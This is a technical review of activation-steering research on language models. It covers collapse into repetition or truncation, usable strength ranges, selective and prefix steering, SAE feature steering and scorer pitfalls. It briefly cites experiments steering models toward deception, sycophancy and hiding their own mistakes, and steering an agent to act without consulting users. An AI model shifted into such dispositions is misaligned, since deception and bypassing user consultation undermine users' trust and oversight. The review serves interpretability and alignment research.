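*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) sorts the failures of steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into repetition collapse, where the model repeats itself, and truncation collapse, where the reply breaks off early. It defines a numerical criterion for each. Across seven behaviors relevant to alignment, collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions. Some behaviors were more vulnerable than others, and the risk could differ between adding a vector and subtracting it. Whether a reply collapses therefore depends on more than the steering strength α.

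Loops might start suddenly in part because a model's own steered sentences act like examples in the prompt. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, prompt examples and steering both add to the log-odds of a behavior. If steered sentences have the same effect as those examples, a reply drifts further toward the behavior as it gets longer, even though α stays constant. With the made-up values used earlier (b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5, k = 0.5), steering at α = 1 gives log-odds of −4 at the start of a reply, −1 after four steered sentences, and 0.5 after nine, when the behavior is more likely than not. This is a conjecture, since Bigelow and colleagues tested only examples they had written into the prompt.

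Truncation probably involves the token that a chat model produces to end its reply. Steering changes this token's probability, as it does for other tokens. If the probability is 0.005 at every position, the average reply is 200 tokens long. Multiplying it by ten cuts the average to 20 tokens, and dividing it by ten raises the average to 2,000. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, adding and subtracting a vector shift a token's log-odds in opposite directions, so a vector that cuts replies short when added could make them run on when subtracted. Endless answers do occur in Llama 3.1, as a later section on capability benchmarks describes.

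### What happens to steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) provide the broadest evidence on steered text of realistic length in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, mostly from 100 pairs of contrasting texts each. Most experiments used α values of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±5, with 250 articles per setting.

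Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability across all datasets and model sizes, but toxicity barely changed until α reached about 2. The results for Llama 3 1B on news articles show the typical sizes of these effects, with the effects of prompting for comparison. The "for" prompts asked for the target property, and the "against" prompts asked for its opposite.

| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | α = 1 | α = 2 |
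|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Sentiment responded almost symmetrically at α = ±1, falling by 0.22 and rising by 0.28, but at α = ±2 it fell by 0.47 and rose by 0.87. Reading difficulty, which positive steering should lower, reached its minimum at α = 1 and rose again at α = 2. Its standard deviation across summaries also doubled at α = 2, from 2.8 to 5.7. Some of the summaries may already have been too damaged for the readability score to mean much.

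Topic scores rose up to α = 2 and then fell at α = 5, where the text degraded. The drop reflects broken summaries and is weak evidence of how strongly the vector still pushes toward the topic.

Braun and colleagues attribute the long flat stretch for toxicity to safety training, which taught the models to avoid toxic text. That likely explains part of it, but a behavior whose probability starts near zero would look flat at first even if its log-odds rose in a straight line. Toxicity is unusual because quality fell before the behavior appeared. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity steering substantially reduced quality at strengths above 1, while under sentiment steering the model's summaries matched human-written ones about equally well at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

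As steering strength rose, the models first began to invent facts that suited the steering. Steering toward positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that the article never mentioned, and negative steering added unfavorable details. Sentiment vectors caused this much more often than readability vectors, presumably because a text can be simplified without changing its facts. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words related to the steering direction, and the toxicity vector often produced loops of toxic keywords.

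Braun and colleagues place the general loss of quality at strengths beyond ±2. They tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range, and we can't tell whether it is gradual or sudden. They identified the invented facts by reading examples, so there is no error rate to plot against α. A summary can become false before it loses fluency, so a usable range based on fluency alone would be too wide.

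### Steering combined with prompting

Asking for the desired property in the prompt barely affected the quality of the summaries. In small models, prompting usually changed the text less than steering did, but in large models the two were about equally effective. Prompting sometimes had the larger effect even in Llama 3 1B. For example, a prompt asking for complex language raised reading difficulty more than steering at α = −2 did.

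Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the largest effects. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at α = ±0.5, while steering alone required α of about ±1.5 to reach the same level. This advantage shrank at higher strengths.

When Braun and colleagues steered a small Qwen model toward a topic, adding a matching prompt made the summaries worse at the same α, especially beyond ±1. They still conclude that combining steering with prompting offers the best balance between control and quality. Both findings can hold because the combination needs a smaller α to reach a given effect. In a fair comparison, where steering has the same effect with and without the prompt, the combination looks better at moderate strengths.

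### Steering only the tokens that need it

Adding the same vector to every token also pushes tokens that already express the behavior. Braun and colleagues skipped any token whose activation was further along the steering direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the behavior.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested selective steering in a more demanding setting, where a system prompt told the model to hide its own mistakes or treat distressed users dismissively, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B.

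The steering direction came from a logistic classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest replies, or compassionate from dismissive ones. The classifier also supplied a boundary between the two groups. Three methods used this direction:

- **Uniform addition** adds αv to every token, scaled so that α = 1 equals the distance between the averages of the two groups.
- **Steering to a target** leaves tokens on the good side of the boundary alone and moves all others to one fixed position among the good examples.
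- **Mirroring** also leaves good tokens alone, and moves each of the others to the opposite side of the boundary, as far beyond it as the token had fallen short.

Suppose that the average dishonest token lies at −4 along the direction, the average honest token at 4, and the boundary at 0. Uniform addition at α = 1 then moves every token by 8:

| Starting position | Uniform addition, α = 1 | Target at 4 | Full mirroring |
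|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods treat a typical dishonest token the same way. They differ for tokens near or beyond the boundary, which uniform addition pushes far past the honest average. Marshall and colleagues, in their affine argument, also find that plain addition changes these tokens unnecessarily.

The methods performed similarly on single replies. A language model scored honesty and coherence separately from 0 to 100. At the best layers, around layer 26 of 80, honesty reached about 62 to 77 and coherence about 87 to 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. Coherence was high partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90 percent of the coherence of a model with a benign prompt. Uniform addition severely reduced coherence at high strengths beyond layer 30 and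 was very sensitive to small changes in layer or strength. The selective methods worked over a wider range of layers and strengths.

The researchers also used cross-entropy to measure how unlikely the steered replies were under the unsteered model with a benign system prompt. For compassion, cross-entropy was lowest at the strengths they had selected, whereas the theory describes a U-shaped loss around α = 0. The results differ because the model here starts under a harmful prompt, so moderate steering brings its replies closer to those it would normally write.

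The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of the model talk to an unsteered copy playing the user, for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. All three methods restored the desired trait. In the compassion test, however, coherence declined over the ten turns with uniform addition but held steady with the selective methods.

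The study tracked repetition by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had occurred before. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so the study included unsteered conversations for comparison. Uniform addition produced the most repetition and mirroring the least. In the honesty test, mirroring stayed close to the honest unsteered model. The settings had passed a coherence test on single replies, so the later decline is good evidence that damage builds up over a conversation.

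How well selective steering avoids changing unrelated text depends on its boundary. In Llama, text unrelated to honesty often fell near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it. Steering to a target moved these tokens too, and the model lost general ability. Mirroring did less harm because it barely moves tokens that are on the dishonest side but close to the boundary.

### Whether direction or length does the damage

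Simply adding a steering vector to a token's activation turns the activation toward the vector and usually changes its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied direction and length separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks involving truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

They measured direction by the cosine between the activation and the steering vector. For an activation of length r with a starting cosine of c, the amount of a unit-length vector needed to reach a target cosine g is

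α = r·[g·√(1 − c²) / √(1 − g²) − c]

If the activation starts at right angles to the vector, c is 0 and the relative dose η is α/r. Raising the cosine to 0.3 then requires η = 0.31, and raising it to 0.7 requires η = 0.98. Plain addition also lengthens the activation, by 5 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

Classifiers trained on activations rescaled to length 1 recognized the concepts almost as well as those trained on the original activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, accuracy on sentiment in short film reviews was 92.4 percent with rescaled activations and 92.5 percent with the originals. A classifier given only the length reached 53.4 percent, close to guessing. The relevant information for these concepts is therefore in the direction of the activations.

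To measure the damage, Aparin and Gaintseva moved every token's activation to a chosen cosine with the steering vector, then either kept its original length or scaled it to a multiple of that length. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value and the change in the target behavior in percentage points. The η column assumes that the vector is simply added to an activation at right angles to it.

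| Cosine after steering | Equivalent η | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Behavior, original length | Behavior, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The change in direction accounts for most of the damage. At the original length, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 adds less than one point to the behavior score and makes perplexity nearly five times as high. Raising it further to 0.7 loses about half of the gain in behavior and makes the predictions useless.

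Lengthening the activation helps only when its direction has already changed a lot. At a cosine of 0.7, making it 20 percent longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Because perplexity is exponential in cross-entropy, this shrinks the rise in cross-entropy only from about 5.0 to 4.4, or by roughly an eighth. These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages of ratios. The largest length factor Aparin and Gaintseva tried, 1.2, gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at that cosine, so a longer activation might have done better.

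Their explanation for the benefit of extra length is that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because lengthening the whole activation enlarges the steered part and the rest by the same factor, and each later layer rescales its input before using it. The extra length could still matter because later layers' outputs count for less when added to a longer activation. If those layers respond badly to the unusual direction, reducing their influence would limit the harm. The published experiments don't test this alternative.

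The effect of preserving length also varies across methods. When Aparin and Gaintseva used plain addition, restoring each activation's original length barely changed the results. When they instead gave every token its own dose, so that all tokens reached the same cosine, restoring the length made the text much less stable at large cosines. Another method that preserved length and turned each activation by a fixed angle also produced much higher perplexity at large doses. Preserving length therefore does not guarantee stability, and how a method spreads the change over tokens also matters.

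That spread comes from differences in activation length. Suppose two tokens have activations of length 80 and 120, both at right angles to a steering vector of length 50. Adding the vector gives them cosines of 0.53 and 0.38 with it. The shorter activation is then in the range where perplexity climbs steeply, while the longer one has barely left the safer range. A single α can therefore be too strong for some tokens in a reply even when it seems fine for the average token.

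### Testing the explanations of collapse

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived that, at very high strength, a steered model gives the same predictions for every prompt. This limit would produce loops of concept words, so it can describe the final state of a collapsed reply, but it doesn't explain why the collapse begins. In the angle experiment, the damage begins long before the limit. At a cosine of 0.5, the part of the activation at right angles to the steering vector is still 1.7 times as large as the steered part, so most of the original information remains.

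According to the activation-manifold account, the damage comes from moving an activation outside the region that ordinary text produces. In a relevant experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed, and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about 22 percent on average, so damage can occur without strengthening the concept or lengthening the activation.

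Rotating activations toward directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot did the most damage, raising perplexity by 32 to 43 percent, compared with 15 to 21 percent for random directions. Under the manifold account, these rotations should do less damage than random ones, since ordinary text moves activations along the high-variance directions all the time. The result fits better with the idea that steering overwrites information the model needs, because those directions probably carry much of it. The evidence is thin, with only two completed cases for each of these two kinds of direction, and the manifold could be curved in ways that a small rotation doesn't reveal.

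The perplexity figures in these tests measure how much steering harms the model's prediction of each token in existing text. They don't capture how mistakes in generated text affect later tokens, so a steering strength that looks tolerable in the table could still make the output collapse after several hundred tokens.

### Stopping after the first tokens

The effects of steering can build up over a reply in two ways. Steering changes the activations again at every new token, and the text already written makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Steering only the first few tokens separates these effects, because the steering stops while the early text stays in the context.

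The collapse study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found that steering only early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the effect on behavior. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found a similar result with Prefix Steering, which steers a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the behavioral effect of continuous steering and did less harm to general ability. Prefix Steering also worked when the task was to format a final answer after long reasoning, well after the steering had ended.

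Steering a single token can have lasting effects because later tokens continue to attend to its activation. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for one attention head with the rest of the context fixed, changing one existing token can have the same effect on the head's output as adding a word to the prompt. The required change depends on which token is attending to the context, and the error grows with distance from the cases where the match is exact. The theorem does not cover the whole model, but it shows how steering one token can act like an instruction.

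Shorter steering also adds less steering in total, which could explain some of the benefit. Zhu and Zhu therefore varied duration and strength together and compared results at similar levels of behavioral control. Short steering still often preserved more of the model's ability. The early text probably carries much of the behavior, while continued steering causes much of the damage. This fits the earlier suggestion that Turner and colleagues could use such a long vector because they added it at only a few positions.

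Whether brief steering is enough probably depends on what it has to counteract. Herbster and colleagues kept the harmful instructions in the context for the whole conversation and argued for correcting the model throughout. The selective methods are a compromise because they stay on but act only when a token crosses the boundary.

### Scoring broken text

A keyword scorer can mistake broken text for a real behavior. For example, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found that, at maximum strength, a keyword scorer counted degenerate text from some models as refusals, although the steering was meant to reduce refusals. Such errors can make steering look ineffective, or even reversed, when the replies have become useless.

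Repetition scores also fail to detect some kinds of breakdown. One measure used by Braun and colleagues is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The text "great news great news great news" has five such sequences, two of them different, so it scores 0.4. A reply that breaks off after "great news" has only one sequence and gets a perfect score of 1. A repetition score can therefore detect loops but not truncation, which researchers can catch by also recording the length of the reply.

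Low perplexity can also be misleading when researchers measure it on the generated text itself. A repetitive loop can have low perplexity and look fluent because a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict. This is one reason to measure repetition too, as Braun and colleagues did.

Disagreement between scorers can be a warning that the text has broken down. When Braun and colleagues combined prompting with steering for readability in Llama 3 3B, their readability measures began to diverge beyond α = 2, where the text was badly damaged. The measures were developed on ordinary writing, so there is no reason to expect them to agree on text that no person would write.

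Coherence scores don't measure invented facts, which were the first problem to appear in the steered summaries. Herbster and colleagues asked their judge to rate fluency, structure and grammar, and a false sentence can score perfectly on all three. To score honesty, they checked replies against a record of what the model should have disclosed, but their compassion test had no comparable check.

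## Surveys of many behaviors and features, and the width of the usable range

Tan's comparison of 40 datasets stopped at α = 1.5, before the output was likely to break down. Several newer studies steer many targets over a wider range and score what the model writes or does. In most of them, the target behavior rises to a peak and then falls as the output breaks down. The peak occurs at very different values of α, and much of that difference comes from the units used for α.

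### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors in five categories:

- style and format cues, such as capital letters or double spacing
- persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
- the five traits of the Five-Factor Model of personality, such as extraversion and neuroticism
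- misalignment behaviors, such as sycophancy, deception and hallucination
- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing

Each behavior had its own difference-of-means vector, which was added at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated every reply from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the behavior, how coherent it was and how relevant it was to the question.

The trait score followed an inverted U, peaking at low to moderate steering strengths. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest strengths. Persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst.

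For most behaviors, a straight line fitted to the trait score over the whole grid, from 1 to 20, sloped downward. The score follows an inverted U and most of the grid lies beyond its peak, so the downward slope doesn't mean that the vectors worked backwards. Tan's slopes, by contrast, describe only a narrow range around zero.

The ranking of the categories is less certain than the shape of the curve. When Bas and Novak compared steering with simply asking for the behavior in the prompt, personality traits came out far ahead of persona archetypes:

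| Category | Average trait score, steering | Average trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They don't explain why the order differs from the one in the sweep. The two analyses may average over different strengths, which would matter a lot if some categories decline at lower strengths than others.

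Bas and Novak interpret the table as showing that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible for public figures. Their finding that hallucination is among the easiest behaviors to steer, with scores more than 60 points above prompting, is harder to accept. Averaged over all steered replies, coherence was only 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance was 44.0, compared with about 80. A model whose replies are incoherent and off topic will probably make false statements, so the hallucination score may partly measure damage. Bas and Novak also warn that the judge may score caricatures above subtler, more realistic replies.

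They also found that the separation between a behavior's positive and negative examples did not predict its average trait score (r = −0.045). The paper describes this separation once as a distance between activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it isn't clear which one they correlated with the average trait score. If it was the distance, the result doesn't contradict Braun's finding that separability, which also accounts for the spread within each group, predicts steerability at small strengths. The raw distance is the length of the steering vector, and a longer vector has more effect at α = 1 but is more likely to break the text at α = 10. These effects could cancel in an average over the whole grid.

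For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples had their peak effect at higher strengths, and they concluded that larger datasets allow stronger steering. Vector length may also explain part of this result, because the vector, which is the difference between two averages, got shorter as they added examples. If 10 examples give a vector of length 6 and 100 examples give one of length 4, then α = 4 with the first and α = 6 with the second both add a vector of length 24. Averaging more examples should also remove noise from the vector's direction, so length may not explain all of the extra tolerance.

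### Five agent traits and three curve shapes

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) counted the model's actions instead of rating its text. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Yap ran it as an agent in 50 scenarios, in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were questions to the user, and in 38 percent of the scenarios it called no tools.

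Yap steered five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The table gives results for three of the vectors, each added at every token. "Other calls" are all tool calls except questions to the user.

| Vector | α | Questions to the user per scenario | Other calls per scenario | Scenarios without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
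| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Yap sorts the five responses into three shapes:

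- **Inverted U with a cliff** (autonomy and deference): the model acts more on its own as α rises, then stops acting altogether.
- **Jump through an unstable middle** (tool use): at α = 1 and 2 the model fails to call a tool more often than it does without steering, but at α = 3 it calls tools in most scenarios, and 88 percent of the calls are web searches.
- **Pure suppression** (persistence and risk calibration): the model asks the user less, but hardly anything replaces the questions.

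The unstable middle appears in the share of scenarios without a tool call, but not in the average number of other calls, which rises at every step, from 0.30 to 4.00. Yap's plots use a third measure, Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For other calls, d rises from 0.32 at α = 1 to 0.63 at α = 2, then falls to 0.39 at α = 3. Since the average more than doubled between α = 2 and α = 3, the drop in d means that the counts had become very uneven. The published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 13 calls at α = 3, so a few scenarios probably account for a large share of the searches.

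Adding the deference vector also made the model ask the user less, which is the opposite of what the vector's name suggests. Torop and colleagues found similarly inverted vectors. The deference vector's curve describes how much the model acts on its own, and the vector can't count as a success at steering toward deference.

Suppressing a model's behavior can also look like successful steering. Yap scores a run as autonomous if it contains no question to the user, so a model that does nothing gets the top score. On this score, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors both reached d = 1.29 at α = 2, higher than the autonomy vector's 0.94. The identical values suggest a ceiling, where no steered run contained a question. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift one shared disposition to act independently. These two results support that conclusion only weakly, although other scores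 that don't count questions also support it.

### Why vector length did not predict tolerance

The three vectors in the table have lengths of 10.58 (autonomy), 23.84 (tool use) and 28.54 (deference). Steering with the autonomy vector still worked at α = 3, where it added a length of 32, but had collapsed by α = 5, where it added 53. The tool-use vector added 72 at α = 3, and the model still called tools in 74 percent of scenarios. Yap steered autonomy at layer 22 and tool use at layer 21, so the residual stream should have a similar length in both cases. Steering with the deference vector added 86 at α = 3 and collapsed, but this was at layer 15, where the residual stream may have a different length.

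The tool-use vector was also larger relative to the stream. Yap gives its size at α = 3 as 12.8 times the stream's "RMS norm", compared with 10.2 times for the deference vector that collapsed. These figures are more likely multiples of the typical size of one of the stream's 2,048 numbers than of its full length, since Aparin and Gaintseva found useless predictions at a relative dose of about 1. Dividing by √2048, or about 45, gives relative doses of 0.28 and 0.23, much closer to those in other studies.

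The risk-calibration and tool-use vectors give the cleanest comparison because both act at layer 21, have similar lengths (22.45 and 23.84), and come from probes that predict their traits about equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). However, they point in nearly unrelated directions. The tool-use vector made the model search the web, while the model made no tool calls in 70 percent of scenarios under the risk-calibration vector. The model's tolerance for steering therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its length, and a probe that detects a trait well may still give a vector that only disrupts the model.

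The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. When Yap added the autonomy vector only while the model was generating its answer, the vector had no detectable effect at α = 1 or 2. Adding it only to the prompt worked, but at α = 3 this left 72 percent of scenarios without a tool call, compared with 36 percent when Yap steered every token. This is a counterexample to Zhu and Zhu's finding that brief steering usually does less damage, though it comes from only 50 scenarios in one model.

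### Sparse autoencoder features and how to scale them

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and b is a constant vector. Yap's autoencoders for the middle layers have 16,384 features, at most 64 of which are active for any token. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which its value is highest. If those texts are all about the Eiffel Tower, researchers treat dᵢ as a direction for the Eiffel Tower and steer by adding αdᵢ to the stream.

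Decoder directions usually have length 1, so α is the length of the added vector. Yap's vectors vary in length because they are weighted sums of many decoder directions, with weights from the probe. Researchers can also convert α to the relative dose η, or divide it by the feature's highest value on ordinary text to show how far steering goes beyond the feature's natural range.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried all three. He was imitating Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one feature until Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge or claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest natural value. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had a highest value of 4.77, so the same rule would give strengths of about 25 to 50. In his tests, almost any strength above 20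 produced gibberish. He doesn't know why Anthropic could go so much higher.

He then swept α up to about 14 on 50 prompts, while a language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction, and fluency. Below 5, the steered model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above 10, it wrote strings of repeated letters, and even the score for mentioning the tower fell. The best α was 8.5, about half the length of the residual stream vector at that layer and 1.8 times the feature's highest natural activation.

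Even at the best value, the results were poor. The average scores were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Louapre combined each reply's three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. The average harmonic mean was only about 0.45, but it would have been 1.0 if every reply had scored exactly the three averages. Many replies must therefore have scored zero on at least one measure.

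Part of the reason is that the best strength depends on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at α = 8 and wrote gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at α = 11. A curve averaged over prompts like these can look like one wide, weak range even if each prompt has its own narrow range.

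Louapre improved the results somewhat by clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value instead of adding to its existing value. Clamping increased mentions of the tower without making the text less fluent, although it had been less effective than addition on Gemma models in the AxBench benchmark. Penalizing repeated words reduced loops. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one. On 400 prompts, an instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67 on the combined measure, compared with 0.44 for plain steering.

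### Predicting a feature's threshold

Sweeping strengths for every feature is expensive, and a trained autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for a way to estimate the necessary strength before running the model. They defined a feature's threshold α* as the smallest strength on their grid that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

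α* = smallest α with R(α) − R(0) ≥ 0.10

where R(α) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. The grid was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, the same for every feature and layer. They tested 75 to 300 features in each setting, all chosen because they were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones.

Their main predictor is neighbor density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest decoder directions. If a neighbor has a cosine of 0.4 with the steered feature, steering at α = 5 also moves the stream by 2 along the neighbor's direction. When the neighbors also promote refusal, they add to the effect, so a smaller α is enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of low-threshold features did point more toward refusal, with an average cosine of 0.129, compared with 0.038 for high-threshold features.

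The table shows the results for Khan's 16,384-feature Gemma autoencoders and for the other two models. The last column is the rank correlation between neighbor density and the threshold among features that reached it. A negative value means that features in crowded neighborhoods tend to need less steering.

| Model | Layer (share of depth) | Never reached the threshold | Median α* | Rank correlation |
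|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 (77%) | 12% | 3 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 (85%) | 27% | 3 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 (92%) | excluded | excluded | −0.13, not significant |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 (48%) | 3% | 3 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 (86%) | 46% | 5 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (47%) | 0% | 5 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 (72%) | 0% | 5 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18 (50%) | 13% | not given | about 0 |

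Density helps to rank features but can't be used to choose α. A regression on all three of Khan's predictors explained almost none of the variation in the size of the threshold, partly because the grid was coarse. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 thresholds were 2, 3 or 5. In Qwen, the features that never reached the threshold tended to have denser neighborhoods, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. The method might still help in deciding which features to try first in a Gemma model.

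The threshold also marks only the lower end of the usable range. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and they removed broken replies (about 24 percent of all replies at layer 20) before calculating the refusal rate, so the rate describes only the replies that remained. Their keyword method missed more than 40 percent of refusals, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat lower.

### Why the fixed grid failed at a late layer

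Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B from their main analysis because so many replies broke down across the grid. They attribute the breakdown to longer activations, which had a typical length of about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. By their account, the same α therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24.

This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which adds αv to the stream. If v has length 1, then α = 20 is a relative dose of 0.27 at layer 22 but only 0.11 at layer 24. A longer stream should make the same grid too weak, as it may have been at layer 36 of the 9B model, where almost half of the features never reached the threshold. If their code instead multiplied α by the length of the activations, the added vector would be 2.5 times longer at layer 24, but the relative dose would be the same at both layers. Either way, the length of the activations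 does not by itself explain the collapse.

The position of layer 24 may matter more. It is almost at the top of a 26-layer model, so the added direction acts nearly directly on the next-token scores, with little computation left to moderate it. Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating the grid separately for each layer. That makes sense whatever caused the collapse, and the calibration should check the text as well as the activation length.

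### Ranges that close before the behavior changes

The usable range runs from the strength where the behavior changes to the strength where the output breaks down. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) calls this range a control window for single neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network, and considers the window closed if the output collapses before the behavior changes. Measuring coherence at every strength shows whether this has happened. If the behavior stays flat until coherence falls to zero, the window is closed. If coherence is high but the scorer can't read any answers, the measurement has failed.

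Positive and negative strengths need separate searches. A neuron may control a behavior in one direction and only break the text in the other, so a search that ignores the sign can mistake the point where text breaks down in the wrong direction for the upper limit of the usable range. This happened once in the study's sweep, and measuring the two directions separately showed that a usable range existed.

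Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, may have found a usable range of steering strengths for one task but not for another. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and used regression to find a direction for each of the Big Five traits at every layer. They added the directions at the last token of the prompt, in all layers at once. The text stayed coherent at steering strengths of |α| up to 0.4 and turned into gibberish beyond that.

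In a forced-choice test, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. As α rose, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted in unevenly spaced steps. Steering had no observable effect when the prompt described an extraverted character. It also had little effect on answers to open-ended questions. Frising and Balcells only inspected examples of these answers and note that personality may be hard to see in them, so the lack of a usable range of steering strengths is one of several explanations.

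### Injected concepts

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. The researchers made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average activations for other words. They told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added one of the vectors to those activations, and asked whether the model noticed a thought and what the thought was about.

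Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to notice one. The same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the successes.

At high strengths, the answers to those unrelated questions became incoherent, while mentions of the injected word kept increasing. Correct reports of an injected thought were most common at middle strengths, so the shape of the curve depends on what counts as success. Random vectors were much less effective. The model detected them only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

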